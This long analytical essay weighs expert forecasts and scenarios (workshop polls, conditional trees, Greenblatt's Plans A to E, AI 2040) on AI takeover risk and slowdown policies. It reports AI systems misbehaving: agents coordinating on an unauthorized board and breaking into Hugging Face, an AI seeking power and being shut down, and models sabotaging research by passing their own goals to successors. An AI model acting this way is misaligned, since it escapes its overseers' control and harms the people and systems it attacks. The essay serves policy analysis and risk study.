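| AI agents improve themselves | API restrictions | 90 percent | 67 percent |
| AI agents improve themselves | API restrictions and model export controls | 90 percent | 60 percent |
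| US compute restrictions by 2025 | A moderate AI catastrophe happens first | 10 percent | 30 percent |

Aldred writes that participants expected compute restrictions to increase the number of frontier labs, because the top labs could no longer pull ahead by using more compute. He doesn't say which of the two percentages for the number of labs is the one with restrictions, but given this expectation, it must be 68 percent.

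This increase may be less alarming than it looks. The workshop counted an actor as at the frontier if its training run used at least a tenth of the compute behind the first *transformative AI*, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did. If the same cut-off applies here, a limit on the largest training runs would lower it and so add frontier actors, even if no smaller lab became more capable.

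The participants who discussed this question agreed that the benefit of slower progress would probably outweigh any harm from a more crowded race. The workshop put a number on how compute restrictions would affect how crowded the race is, but Aldred reports no forecast of how much the restrictions would slow progress, which is their main benefit.

The forecasts about self-improvement reflect a worry from early 2023, when programs such as Auto-GPT had begun to run language models as agents. Participants thought these agents might repeatedly improve their own "wrappers", the software around the model. The proposed restriction would stop models from calling their own *API*, the interface through which other software uses a model. The proposed export controls would make it illegal for anyone in the United States to open-source a model above a certain level of capability.

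Aldred concludes that participants were most optimistic about these two policies, and he singles out API restrictions, but his figures suggest that the combination matters more. Participants gave API restrictions a 7 percent chance of being in place by 2027 and both policies together a 5 percent chance, which leaves 2 percent for API restrictions alone. They put the chance of self-improvement at 67 percent with API restrictions and 60 percent with both policies. For those figures to be consistent, the chance with API restrictions alone would have to be about 85 percent, close to the 90 percent without them. Rounding could move the 85 percent by several points, and medians from small groups need not be consistent at all. Still, a government that read only the summary might adopt API restrictions alone, which these figures suggest would be less effective than adopting both policies.

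### The missing link to catastrophe

API restrictions lower the forecast chance of self-improvement by 23 percentage points. Turning that into a change in risk also requires an estimate of how much more likely a catastrophe is if agents do improve themselves, which Aldred does not report.

Another of the workshop's forecasts allows a rough upper limit on how much API restrictions would reduce catastrophic risk. Participants gave a 2 percent chance that AI would kill more than 10 percent of the world's population by 2030. If such a catastrophe always requires self-improving agents, and API restrictions reduce the risk only by preventing such agents, the restrictions would lower the risk by 2030 from about 2.0 to 1.5 percent. The reduction would be smaller if AI could also cause a catastrophe in other ways.

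Lowering the risk by half a percentage point would be an enormous benefit when the harm is the death of 800 million people. But it is far less than 23 points, which shows that participants considered this kind of self-improvement likely but seldom catastrophic, at least before 2030. Campaigning for the policy would have an even smaller benefit. On these assumptions, a campaign that doubled the chance of API restrictions from 7 to 14 percent would lower the risk by at most 0.04 points.

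Even this rough calculation is impossible for compute restrictions. The chance of more than ten frontier actors rises by 17 percentage points, but additional actors make a catastrophe more likely in some formal models of racing and less likely in others.

### How the forecasts turned out

Several of the workshop's deadlines have passed or are about to. Two events that participants considered less likely than not have happened.

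Participants gave a 15 percent chance that developers would have to report large training runs by 2026. In January 2024, the White House announced that it had used the Defense Production Act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report planned and ongoing training to the Commerce Department (Mintz, 2024). President Trump later rescinded the order behind this requirement (Crowell & Moring, *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*), so the answer would be different if the question required the rule to still be in force in 2026. Either way, such a rule came in about eight months, much sooner than participants expected.

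They also gave a 45 percent chance that open-source developers would produce an equivalent of GPT-4 by 2027. Models that anyone can download passed that level well before the deadline. The forecast was reasonable, though it rated this outcome slightly less likely than not. The outcome matters for policies on access because restricting one company's model achieves less when a free alternative is nearly as good.

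The forecasts of tougher policies look more accurate. Participants gave compute restrictions a 15 percent chance of being introduced by 2027, and with less than a month left, that is very unlikely to happen. According to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, the president's June 2026 order on frontier AI expressly rules out using its framework to justify mandatory licensing.

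The API and export-control forecasts are harder to judge. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes a June 12, 2026 letter requiring Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, even through an API. Anthropic could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled the models for everyone. Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* reports that the controls ended on June 30, and the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models* reports that Anthropic had added more safeguards by then.

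For 18 days, the United States had both an API restriction and an export control on AI models, but this probably doesn't count as the combination to which the workshop gave a 5 percent chance. The order applied to one company, responded to fears about cyberattacks, and did not stop models from calling their own APIs or ban the open-sourcing of powerful models. We also can't learn anything about the order from the workshop's forecast that the policies it considered would reduce self-improvement. If a panel estimates the effects of "export controls" in general, its estimates may not apply to any real law.

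The Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts had a similar problem. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. The survey closed on June 10, two days before the letter to Anthropic. The letter did not count as such a restriction because the models were already public.

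Forecasts of what a policy would do are even harder to check than forecasts of whether it will happen. If nobody adopts API restrictions, we can compare the 90 percent forecast with events, but we will never learn whether the 67 percent forecast for a world with restrictions was right. The policy's effect is the difference between what happens with it and what happens without it, and we observe only one of these outcomes. Many similar laws in different places would help, as would a law that applies to only some developers.

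### How risk depends on the date

The workshop's published forecasts include the overall chance of a catastrophe, but not how that chance depends on speed, competition, misuse or safety spending. Other forecasters have estimated how it depends on speed, but have not connected their estimates to a policy.

In 2022, someone asked the readers of an online forum how the risk of an existential catastrophe depends on when AGI arrives, having found no survey that had asked this. One respondent gave these estimates:

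| Arrival of AGI | Chance of arrival in this period | Risk of catastrophe if it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 1 percent | 65 percent |
| 2025 to 2030 | 8 percent | 60 percent |
| 2030 to 2040 | 28 percent | 55 percent |
| 2040 to 2060 | 25 percent | 50 percent |
| After 2060 | 38 percent | 45 percent |

Weighting each risk by the chance of arrival gives a total of 50.45 percent. Suppose a policy would delay AGI until the 2030s if it would otherwise have arrived in the late 2020s. This moves the 8 percent chance from the second row to the third, and the total risk falls by 0.08 × 5, or only 0.4 percentage points.

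The reduction is so small mainly because the respondent thought early AGI was unlikely. Someone who shared the respondent's view of the risks but was certain that AGI would otherwise arrive before 2030 would expect a reduction of 5 points, more than ten times as much. Two experts can therefore agree about the whole response curve and still disagree about whether a delay is worthwhile. A panel should ask about arrival dates separately, especially since forecasts of AGI have changed a lot since 2022.

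The curve is also fairly flat. Risk falls by about 0.7 points per year of delay between the middle of the second period and the middle of the third, and by about 0.3 points per year after that. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* assumed 1 point per year.

The respondent explained this by describing different ways the future could go well. In some, making AI safe is fairly easy, and the date hardly matters. In others, researchers solve a hard technical problem largely without help from governments, and more time improves their chances. In a third group, coordination slows AI down enough for the technical work to succeed. The respondent was unsure whether a later date would help in this third group, because the developers leading the race by then might care less about safety. A panel could ask about each group separately, since they call for different kinds of expertise.

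The Forecasting Research Institute published newer estimates in 2026, in which risk rises much more steeply with the speed of AI progress. Its experts estimated the probability that AI causes a catastrophe killing more than 10 percent of the world's population. If AI progresses slowly until 2030, the median estimate is 0.08 percent by 2030, 1 percent by 2050 and 2 percent by 2100. If it progresses rapidly, the medians are 1, 5 and 10 percent. Going from rapid to slow progress corresponds to a hazard multiplier of about 0.19 for the period to 2100, compared with the forum respondent's 0.87 for delaying AGI from the late 2020s to the 2030s.

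The two curves measure different things. The forum respondent assumes that AGI arrives and varies only the date. In the newer survey, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers under slow progress, and can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks under rapid progress. An expert might give a lower risk for slow progress because society has more time to prepare, or because slow progress suggests that AI will never become very powerful. Only the first reason supports slowing down. Both optimists and pessimists wrote that faster progress leaves less time to adapt, so preparation time explains at least some of the difference in risk.

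The meaning of "slow" is also disputed. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, a forum post from November 2025, argues that the slowest scenario in the survey series describes AGI or something close to it by the end of 2030. If respondents read the scenario this way, the curve has no point for a policy strict enough to keep AI well below that level.

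Read literally, the newer curve implies that a policy moving 10 points of probability from rapid to slow progress would lower the risk through 2100 by 0.8 points. Nobody has asked these experts whether any particular law would do that.

### Learning that AGI is late and making it late

A more serious problem is that both curves describe how risky the world would be if we learned that AI had advanced quickly or slowly, whereas a government needs to know what would happen if it changed the speed. The two can differ because whatever made AI advance quickly or slowly may also affect risk in other ways.

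Suppose an expert thinks AGI could be either easy or hard to build. If it is easy, it will arrive this decade, many groups will soon be able to copy it, and the risk is 60 percent. If it is hard, it will arrive decades later, only a few careful organizations will manage it, and the risk is 40 percent. The expert, asked about the risk for each date, will correctly report that it is 20 points lower if AGI arrives late. But a law that delays AGI does not make it hard to build. If many groups are waiting to build it when the delay ends, the risk could still be 60 percent.

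A conditional estimate can also make delay look worse than it is. AGI might arrive late because a war destroyed the factories that make advanced chips, and the surviving countries might be too hostile to cooperate on safety. An expert considering this scenario will give a fairly high risk for late arrival, even if a delay by peaceful agreement would be very beneficial. The effect of a delay depends on its cause, so a single curve of risk by arrival date cannot be right for every policy.

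The workshop's forecasts about channels may have the same flaw. Governments might be more likely to restrict compute when many companies are already close to the frontier. Some of the gap between 51 and 68 percent would then reflect the reason for the restrictions rather than their effect. Reassuringly, participants explained the gap as an effect of the restrictions. For API restrictions, the bias could go either way. A government cautious enough to adopt them would probably take other precautions too, which would make the restrictions look more effective. But it might also act only once agents were close to improving themselves, which would make them look less effective.

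Better wording can reduce the problem. The question could describe a legislature so evenly divided over a specific bill that the result depends on whether one member misses a train. Experts would then estimate the risk if the bill passes and if it fails. Because the bill's passage would reveal almost nothing else about the world, the difference between the two estimates should be close to the bill's effect. Those running the panel could also ask the ordinary conditional question and have any expert whose answers to the two versions differ explain why.

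### Warning shots and conditional trees

The confusion is easiest to see with a *warning shot*, an AI incident serious enough to alert people to a greater danger. Such an incident is evidence that AI is dangerous, but it may also frighten governments into acting. The workshop's participants expected the effect on governments to be strong, and judged US compute restrictions three times as likely after a moderate catastrophe. They also thought a moderate catastrophe was 80 percent likely by 2030, though their threshold was low. A disaster counted if it led one senior minister of a permanent member of the UN Security Council to express concern publicly.

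Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI is equally likely to be dangerous or fairly safe, and that a warning shot always reduces the later risk:

| Kind of AI | Chance of a warning shot | Later risk without one | Later risk with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 60 percent | 30 percent | 20 percent |
| Fairly safe | 10 percent | 2 percent | 1 percent |

A forecaster who believes this table should put the risk at 10.6 percent if there is no warning shot and 17.3 percent if there is one. The forecast is higher with a warning shot, even though a warning shot lowers the risk in both rows, because most warning shots happen when AI is dangerous. In this example, preventing small accidents increases the risk of extinction, but anyone who treated the warning shot as a channel and calculated its multiplier from those two forecasts would conclude that preventing them reduces the risk.

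McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) collected forecasts of this kind in *Conditional Trees*. A *conditional tree* is a simplified Bayesian network in which each event makes the final outcome more or less likely. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three *superforecasters*, generalists with excellent forecasting records, about events that would change their estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. They wrote 75 questions from these interviews, then asked 11 experts and eight superforecasters to forecast some of the events and estimate the chance of extinction if each one happened.

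The results are *relative risks*, the chance of extinction given the event divided by the forecaster's overall estimate:

| Event | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems deprive many people of money, votes or freedom of movement by 2030 | 1.9 | 13.4 |
| AI arms race with no dominant country or company by 2030 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI after it seeks power, by 2050 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
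| Heavy AI investment with poor prospects for safety by 2070 | 4.2 | 1.3 |

McCaslin and colleagues did not intend these figures to be used as multipliers, for example by taking 1.1 as the effect of racing. They explain in a footnote that the links can be causal but need not be, and that they did not ask experts about causes in the interviews. They wanted to find questions whose answers would be informative, and evidence can be very informative about an outcome without causing it.

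One reader was surprised that experts thought extinction more likely after a warning shot, since it might push politicians to act. The researchers replied that only four to six experts had answered each question, and that the event they asked about, AI systems taking away people's basic freedoms, might not provoke a useful reaction. In a separate project involving many of the same people, they had asked about escalating incidents that killed many people or did great damage, and the participants most worried about AI said such incidents would lower their estimate of the final risk. The effect of a warning shot on experts' risk estimates therefore seems to depend a lot on the incident.

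The bottom row of the table is even less suitable as a multiplier. Its event combines high spending on compute, insufficient political attention to safety, and agreement among experts that aligning AI is very difficult, so it doesn't isolate the effect of safety spending. A government can change political attention but not how difficult alignment is, and that difficulty may account for most of the 4.2.

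A relative risk also compares the risk of extinction if the event happens with the forecaster's overall estimate, which already allows for the chance that it will. Experts gave the arms race a 38 percent chance on average, so a relative risk of 1.1 means that extinction is about 1.2 times as likely with an arms race as without one. The gap between the two ratios is small here but grows with the size of the effect and the chance of the event.

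With so few respondents, one person can determine the result. The 13.4 in the table comes almost entirely from a superforecaster who thought the event very unlikely but would raise their estimate of the chance of extinction from 0.1 percent to 10 percent if it happened. The other seven respondents' estimates gave an average relative risk of about 1.

A follow-up survey, in which seven superforecasters considered all sixteen combinations of four alarming events, is more useful for testing the method. If all four events happened, the group's estimate would be 10.7 times as high as before. When the superforecasters had judged the same events separately, the relative risks were 13.4, 1.9, 23.2 and 2.4. Multiplying these gives about 1,400, which would raise the group's original probability estimate from 0.25 percent to over 350 percent.

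A few extreme answers partly caused this absurd result. The other cause is that the events overlap as evidence that AI is dangerous, so someone who has already seen three learns less from the fourth. An analyst who collects conditional forecasts for four channels separately and multiplies them could make the same error without noticing, because channel multipliers are usually close enough to 1 that the product still looks plausible.

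McCaslin and colleagues rank questions by their *value of information*, which depends on how much an event would change a forecast and how likely the event is. Among superforecasters, a popular question about compute restrictions scored 0.13 percent of the maximum, compared with 3.55 percent for a question about AI systems taking away people's freedoms. The low score doesn't mean that compute restrictions would achieve little. A policy that would halve the risk but has a 1 percent chance of adoption would also score low, and it may still be the best thing for a government to do.

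### Surveys of goals and of risks

A larger survey asked experts about many channels, but not about the size of their effects. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities invited 229 people with knowledge of AI governance and received 107 responses. It asked respondents how they would feel about funding for each of 53 intermediate goals, how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was, and when they expected transformative AI.

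A respondent might oppose funding a goal because achieving it would not reduce the risk, because nobody could achieve it, or because others were already funding it. Only the first reason concerns a channel's effect on risk, which is the second judgment in a decomposed estimate. Respondents estimated the overall risk but not how much each goal would lower it, so nobody can calculate multipliers from their answers. Rethink Priorities provides its summary of the results only on request, which limits public scrutiny. The survey's list of goals could still help a panel check that it has not overlooked a channel.

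By contrast, the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gives probabilities of catastrophe with and without a policy, but doesn't estimate the policy's effect through each channel. It divides the question into 24 types of risk, and experts estimated severity only for risks within their expertise. This provides one benefit of decomposition, since a specialist in cyberattacks need not judge AI's effects on employment. But each answer is still a single overall estimate.

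Experts expect policy to reduce some risks more than others. For weapons and cyberattacks, their mean probability of catastrophe falls from 21 to 12 percent, a hazard multiplier of about 0.54. For the concentration of power, it falls from 18 to 11 percent, a multiplier of 0.59. Among the most severe risks, the strongest effect is on "competitive dynamics", where the probability falls from 16.6 to about 7 percent, a multiplier of 0.40. If this is right, policies against racing deserve more attention than they would get from a ranking by baseline risk alone.

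However, competitive dynamics is a channel through which harm arises. The study defines it as a race that makes developers and states more likely to release unsafe systems. A catastrophe caused by racing would presumably involve a cyberattack, a misaligned AI or another harm on the list. The categories also overlap in other ways. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI that helps make a biological weapon could belong under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

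The 24 estimates therefore can't be added up as if they were for separate hazards. Experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe in the baseline. If these risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe within five years would be at least 85 percent. Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the estimates this way, because they did not ask for a joint probability and the outcomes are probably correlated. To calculate how much a policy lowers the total risk, a panel would first have to take racing off the list of catastrophes and estimate its effect on each of the others.

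## Comparing national strategies by the time they buy for safety work

A few researchers have estimated the risk of an AI takeover under whole national strategies, ranging from an international agreement to an all-out race. They explain the differences in risk mainly by how much time a country or company can spare for safety. Political will determines that time, and more time allows more safety work, which lowers the chance of a takeover. Unlike the surveys, these comparisons give figures for both a channel (time for safety work) and the risk. But the researchers judged both figures rather than calculating the risk from the time.

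### Five levels of political will

In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, describes five plans, each requiring less political will than the one before. In Plan A, strong international cooperation slows the takeoff and gives researchers ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety work. In Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months this way. In Plan D, the company's leaders offer little support, and a small internal team does what it can with limited compute. In Plan E, almost nobody tries to reduce the risk.

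Charbel Raphael, a critic of the framework, reproduced Greenblatt's estimates in a comment:

| Plan | Time for safety work | Probability of the plan | Takeover risk under the plan | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 years | 5 percent | 7 percent | 0.35 points |
| B | 1 to 3 years | 10 percent | 13 percent | 1.30 points |
| C | 2 to 9 months | 25 percent | 20 percent | 5.00 points |
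| D | A small team, no set lead | 45 percent | 45 percent | 20.25 points |
| E | Almost none | 15 percent | 75 percent | 11.25 points |

The contributions add up to a total risk of 38.15 percent. Since the total is a weighted average, readers can use the table to calculate how much it falls when a better plan becomes more likely. Moving 10 points of probability from Plan D to Plan C lowers the total by 0.10 × (45 − 20), or 2.5 points. Moving them from D to A lowers it by 3.8 points, and from E to D by 3 points. On these figures, getting a careless company to accept a small safety team lowers risk slightly more than getting a company with such a team to use its lead for safety work.

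Making a plan safer is more useful when the plan is more likely. Cutting the risk under Plan D by a tenth would lower total risk by about 2 percentage points, while doing the same for Plan A would lower it by less than 0.04 points. This is why Greenblatt recommends concentrating on Plans C and D, even though Plan A is by far the safest.

The table also shows roughly how the takeover hazard falls as the lead grows, very steeply at first. A lead of two to nine months cuts the hazard by about 63 percent compared with Plan D. Extending the lead to between one and three years cuts the remaining hazard by 38 percent, and extending it to ten years cuts what is then left by 48 percent.

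A government should not use these percentages as multipliers for a mandatory delay, because a company that chooses to spend its whole lead on safety is probably also more willing to act on warning signs or withdraw a dangerous model. A law that forced a careless company to wait six months might achieve much less.

Charbel Raphael questions whether the United States could spend one to three years on safety in Plan B while China kept going. Greenblatt replied briefly that the United States could sabotage Chinese AI companies. If the objection doubled Plan B's risk to 26 percent, total risk would rise by only 1.3 points, because Greenblatt considers Plan B unlikely. But a company that uses its lead for safety work in Plan C also has to worry about China. Doubling Plan C's risk to 40 percent would make it barely safer than Plan D, and moving 10 points of probability from D to C would then reduce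 total risk by only half a point. The objection therefore weakens the recommendation more than the estimate of total risk.

### The plans in AI 2040

Greenblatt also co-wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* with five others. In this scenario, published in July 2026, the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Hamamoto's *What Is AI 2040?* (2026) describes the scenario and its alternatives in detail.

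In the recommended Plan A, the two countries make a deal in 2029. They declare their AI chips, admit each other's inspectors and pause all new training while they set up better verification. Development resumes in 2030 at a slower pace, with almost all AI research made public so that rivals and auditors can check it. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, the countries pause again and spend about five years learning how far they can trust it.

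In Plan B, the United States sabotages Chinese AI development and uses the larger lead for safety work. In Plan C+, domestic regulation slows American companies by at least two months. In Plan C, there is no such regulation, but the leading company slows down by at least a month. Plan D is a race at nearly full speed, with at least 1 percent of resources going to safety.

Eli Lifland, another author, compared the plans in a supplement to the scenario. His estimates assume that the United States attempts each plan from early 2029, and they cover good and bad implementations. The last column gives the range of five authors' views.

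| Plan | Length of takeoff | Chance of avoiding a takeover | Chance of a great future | Chance that the plan happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified slowdown with China | About 6 years | 72 percent | 42 percent | 3 to 15 percent |
| B: sabotage of China | 2 to 3 years | 50 percent | 25 percent | 8 to 15 percent |
| C+: domestic regulation | About 1.5 years | 45 percent | 25 percent | 8 to 25 percent |
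| C: leading company slows down | About 1.1 years | 40 percent | 20 percent | 10 to 20 percent |
| D: race | About 1 year | 25 percent | 10 percent | 25 to 50 percent |

Takeoff here means the period from AI that fully automates coding to AI capable of taking over. According to Hamamoto, Lifland is "very much not confident" in the precise numbers but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B to D.

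The plan letters do not always mean the same thing. *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, an earlier guest post by Marsh on the group's blog, uses "burn the lead" as another name for Plan B, but the scenario uses it for Plan C. Marsh puts existential risk under Plan A at no more than about half the risk under Plan B. Lifland puts takeover risk at 28 percent under Plan A and 50 percent under Plan B, and Greenblatt puts it at 7 and 13 percent, so for both, the risk under Plan A is slightly over half the risk under Plan B. This agreement is weak evidence, since Greenblatt and Lifland wrote the scenario together and Marsh worked closely with the group.

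### How much of the difference comes from time

Lifland's estimates of takeover risk fall as the takeoff gets longer, but the extra time probably doesn't explain the whole drop. Plan C's takeoff is only about five weeks longer than Plan D's, yet its risk is 15 points lower. Plan A's takeoff is five years longer than Plan C's, and its risk is another 32 points lower. A company that is willing to slow down at all probably also takes safety more seriously than its rivals, which would help explain the large drop from Plan D to Plan C.

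The plans differ far more in the amount of safety work than in the time they buy for it. Lifland expects 200 researcher-years of safety work under Plan D and a million under Plan A. From Plan D to Plan A, safety compute rises from the equivalent of 500,000 H100 chips running for a year to 100 billion, and the takeover hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.33, a multiplier of about 0.24.

These figures fit several response curves. If the longer takeoff caused the whole reduction, each doubling of its length would cut the hazard by about 43 percent. If the extra researchers caused it, each doubling of researcher-years would cut the hazard by 11 percent, and if the extra compute did, each doubling of compute would cut it by 8 percent. An analyst who estimated each channel this way and then multiplied the three effects would count the same reduction three times, and would put Plan A's takeover risk at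 1.8 percent instead of 28 percent.

The authors also disagree about how much the extra years would help. Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's executive director, puts the risk of a takeover at 90 percent in Plan D and about 70 percent in Plan C. Greenblatt puts it at 45 percent in Plan D and about 20 percent in Plan C, the same as in 2025. For Plan A, the authors' estimates range from 19 to 30 percent, so Greenblatt's is at least 19 percent, up from 7 percent in 2025.

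Going from Plan C to Plan A would lower takeover risk by at least 40 points in Kokotajlo's view and by at most about one in Greenblatt's. The one-point figure may be misleading, because the estimates for the two plans come from different parts of the project and may assume different implementations. Greenblatt still calls Plan A the best plan anyone has written up. But if his numbers are right, a few months of real restraint by one company would achieve nearly all of the reduction in risk, whereas if Kokotajlo's are right, a government would need the treaty.

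Lifland puts the takeover risk in Plan C at about 50 percent in the scenario but 60 percent in the table. That difference is larger than the 5-point gaps between Plans B, C+ and C, so the table is a poor guide to which of those three is safest.

### Slowing American companies without a treaty

AI companies and their employees have begun to argue for slower development too. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, Amodei argued in the essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that the industry should slow the growth of AI capabilities.

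Hamamoto attributes the essay's timing to progress toward AI that improves itself and to an incident in which about 1,200 AI agents coordinated on an unauthorized message board and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Within hours, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would also accept embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside an AI company. This is a much smaller concession than slowing down, so it is weak evidence that rivals would follow a company that slowed down.

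In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four ways for the US government to slow AI companies down without waiting for a deal with China. The simplest is a temporary pause, which the government could impose by, for instance, requiring companies to use all their compute to serve customers. Its effect would be almost entirely on development speed. During the pause, companies could still prepare training data for later, and human researchers could still make existing models cheaper to run.

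The second option requires companies to reserve minimum shares of their compute, for example 70 percent for customers and 25 percent for safety research. These floors affect both speed and safety spending. Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, so the group would require companies to publish nearly everything they do with the safety share. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the full cost but have to share the results with its competitors. The group suggests starting with a safety floor of about 5 percent and raising it once the publication rules work.

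Counting the capability gains from safety work, the floors leave the equivalent of 10 percent of compute for capability research. Kokotajlo recommended about the same share to a US Senate subcommittee in September, citing estimates that leading labs now use around half their compute for AI research and development. In Gan's model, where speed depends on the square root of research compute, going from 50 to 10 percent would slow progress to about 45 percent of the speed it would otherwise have.

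Another option is an age limit, under which companies could use an AI model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. How much this slows development depends on how fast AI is improving. In the scenario's version of Plan D, AI makes software research 5 times as fast as today in early 2030 and 250 times as fast by late 2030. A company limited to nine-month-old models in late 2030 would get roughly the 5-fold speedup, though the rule would also have slowed the earlier progress. If AI improved slowly, a nine-month-old model would be nearly as good as a new one, so the rule would barely slow development.

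The age limit also affects risk in ways that a speed multiplier wouldn't capture. It delays when a company's AI research starts to depend on models that could sabotage it, for example by giving the next model their own goals. And since the public would probably get each model before the company could use it for research, society would have more warning of what AI can do.

The last option is a cap on risk itself. Outside assessors with employee-level access would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the government would require it to stay below a limit such as 1 percent a month. Companies could meet the limit by slowing down, choosing safer designs, monitoring their models better or withdrawing a model that misbehaved. Lawmakers therefore wouldn't need to estimate how each channel affects risk when they write the law, but the assessors would have to do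 so later, under pressure from the companies. The AI Futures Project also warns that a monthly cap may do little for research that helps only in the long run.

The group thinks fixed compute floors would gain most of their extra time too early, while AI is still fairly weak. It prefers a slowdown late in the takeoff, when the danger is greater and capable models can help with safety research. But in Gan's baseline model, an early pause is best. A panel could easily overlook this disagreement if it asked only how many months a law would add.

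### Checking the risk cap

In the AI Futures Project's example, the takeoff would last 18 months at full speed. The cap is the strict regime that lowers the takeover risk from 75 to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. The group writes that with three frontier companies, this means an average risk of roughly 1 percent a month, apparently for each company.

A 40 percent risk corresponds to a total hazard of 0.51. Three companies that each add 1 percent a month reach that total in about 17 months, so the figures are consistent only if the takeoff takes about as long under the cap as it would at full speed, but the policy is meant to lengthen it. If the companies took an extra year, for a total of 30 months, the same monthly rate would produce a 60 percent risk. Keeping the risk to 40 percent over those 30 months would require an average of about 0.57 percent a month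 per company.

The group calls its numbers an example, and "roughly 1 percent" could be a rounded 0.57. The difference still matters to a regulator, because the total risk depends on the number of companies and the length of the takeoff as well as the monthly limit. Four companies at the same limit would use up the 0.51 in about 13 months. Even 1 percent a month is very high by the standards of other industries. Per hour, it is about 14,000 times the limit US aviation regulators set for a catastrophic aircraft failure.

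### How much lead a slowdown would cost

The AI Futures Project thinks each month of delay shortens the United States' lead over China by less than a month, contrary to a common argument against slowing down. It puts the American lead in capabilities at about four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States stopped. Much of China's progress depends on copying American algorithms and on distillation, which means training models on the outputs of stronger ones, and Chinese companies would then have nothing newer to copy.

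On those figures, each month of halted American development shortens the American lead by between a third and two thirds of a month. The United States could still gain at most about a year for safety work by acting alone. The group thinks an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

Theft could make racing even less useful. The group does not think American companies can protect their models from foreign governments, so China might obtain a superhuman AI soon after an American company built it. If the United States slowed down and used the time to improve security, it might have a larger lead when such systems arrived. But if a law delayed training without requiring better security, the United States could lose its lead and gain nothing.

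A larger lead is not always safer either. Marsh points out that a larger lead would let American companies spend more on safety without falling behind, and that China would have more reason to negotiate if it expected to lose the race. But a country that expects to win may not want a deal. People at the AI Futures Project therefore disagree about whether export controls on chips, which widen the lead, are good or bad. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* adds that if advanced AI arrives later, society has longer to deal with its other effects, but authoritarian countries will probably control more of the future.

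### Doubts about what a delay achieves

The journalist Timothy B. Lee, quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, finds the scenario behind the plan implausible because he doubts that superintelligence would be close to all-powerful. Other critics think superintelligence is a long way off. The post is sympathetic to Plan A but agrees that anyone who thinks AI won't be able to take over in the coming decades should oppose it, because a slowdown would then delay useful technology without preventing a takeover.

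By the AI Futures Project's own count, AI progress in 2025 was about 65 percent as fast as its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, had forecast. In August 2026 it put the figure at 70 to 90 percent. The forecasts were therefore somewhat too fast, but not wildly wrong. This record is of limited help here because it doesn't test the assumption that matters most for the plans, that progress will speed up enormously once AI automates AI research.

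Even someone who gives Lifland's assumptions only a 10 percent chance of being right, and sees no risk of a takeover otherwise, should expect Plan A to lower the risk by 4.7 percentage points compared with Plan D. Whether this is worth a ten-year slowdown depends on the slowdown's downsides, which the table leaves out. The age limit on research models suits such a person better than a treaty, because it would do little harm if the fast takeoff never came.

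Other critics think Plan A doesn't slow AI down enough. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute expects people working with AI on alignment would convince themselves of wrong answers and carry on. He prefers Plan S, an indefinite halt, though he thinks attempting Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the scenario's creators believe people can't prevent superintelligence but can delay it until the world is ready.

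The authors are nevertheless sympathetic to Plan S and think it might be better than Plan A. In the passage quoted in the *Executive summary*, they say the choice depends partly on whether a US–China deal would last and whether building more capable AI early in the deal would help much with safety. A lasting deal favors a halt, because researchers can take as long as they need. If the deal is likely to collapse, Plan A may leave the world better prepared, because researchers will have learned from more capable models before the race restarts. Lifland's table has no estimate for Plan S, the alternative Lifland takes most seriously.

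History gives some reason to doubt that a deal would last. Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, considers the deal's collapse the biggest danger of going too slowly. He notes that the START treaties limited US and Russian nuclear weapons for decades, but the two countries let the last one expire in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. In *Introducing Plan A*, he reports an estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing AI chips. The group calculates that a country would need more than a decade to turn the chips inspectors missed into a decisive advantage, so the treaty has a rough deadline.

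A failed deal could even make the takeoff faster, because countries would have accumulated chips that the agreement kept out of AI research and could use them all at once when it ended. In the scenario, each country addresses this by building its new data centers where the other could easily seize or destroy them. China would build in Canada and the United States would build in Mongolia, so a country that broke the deal would lose much of its compute. Several readers doubted that Canadian voters or American politicians would accept such an arrangement.

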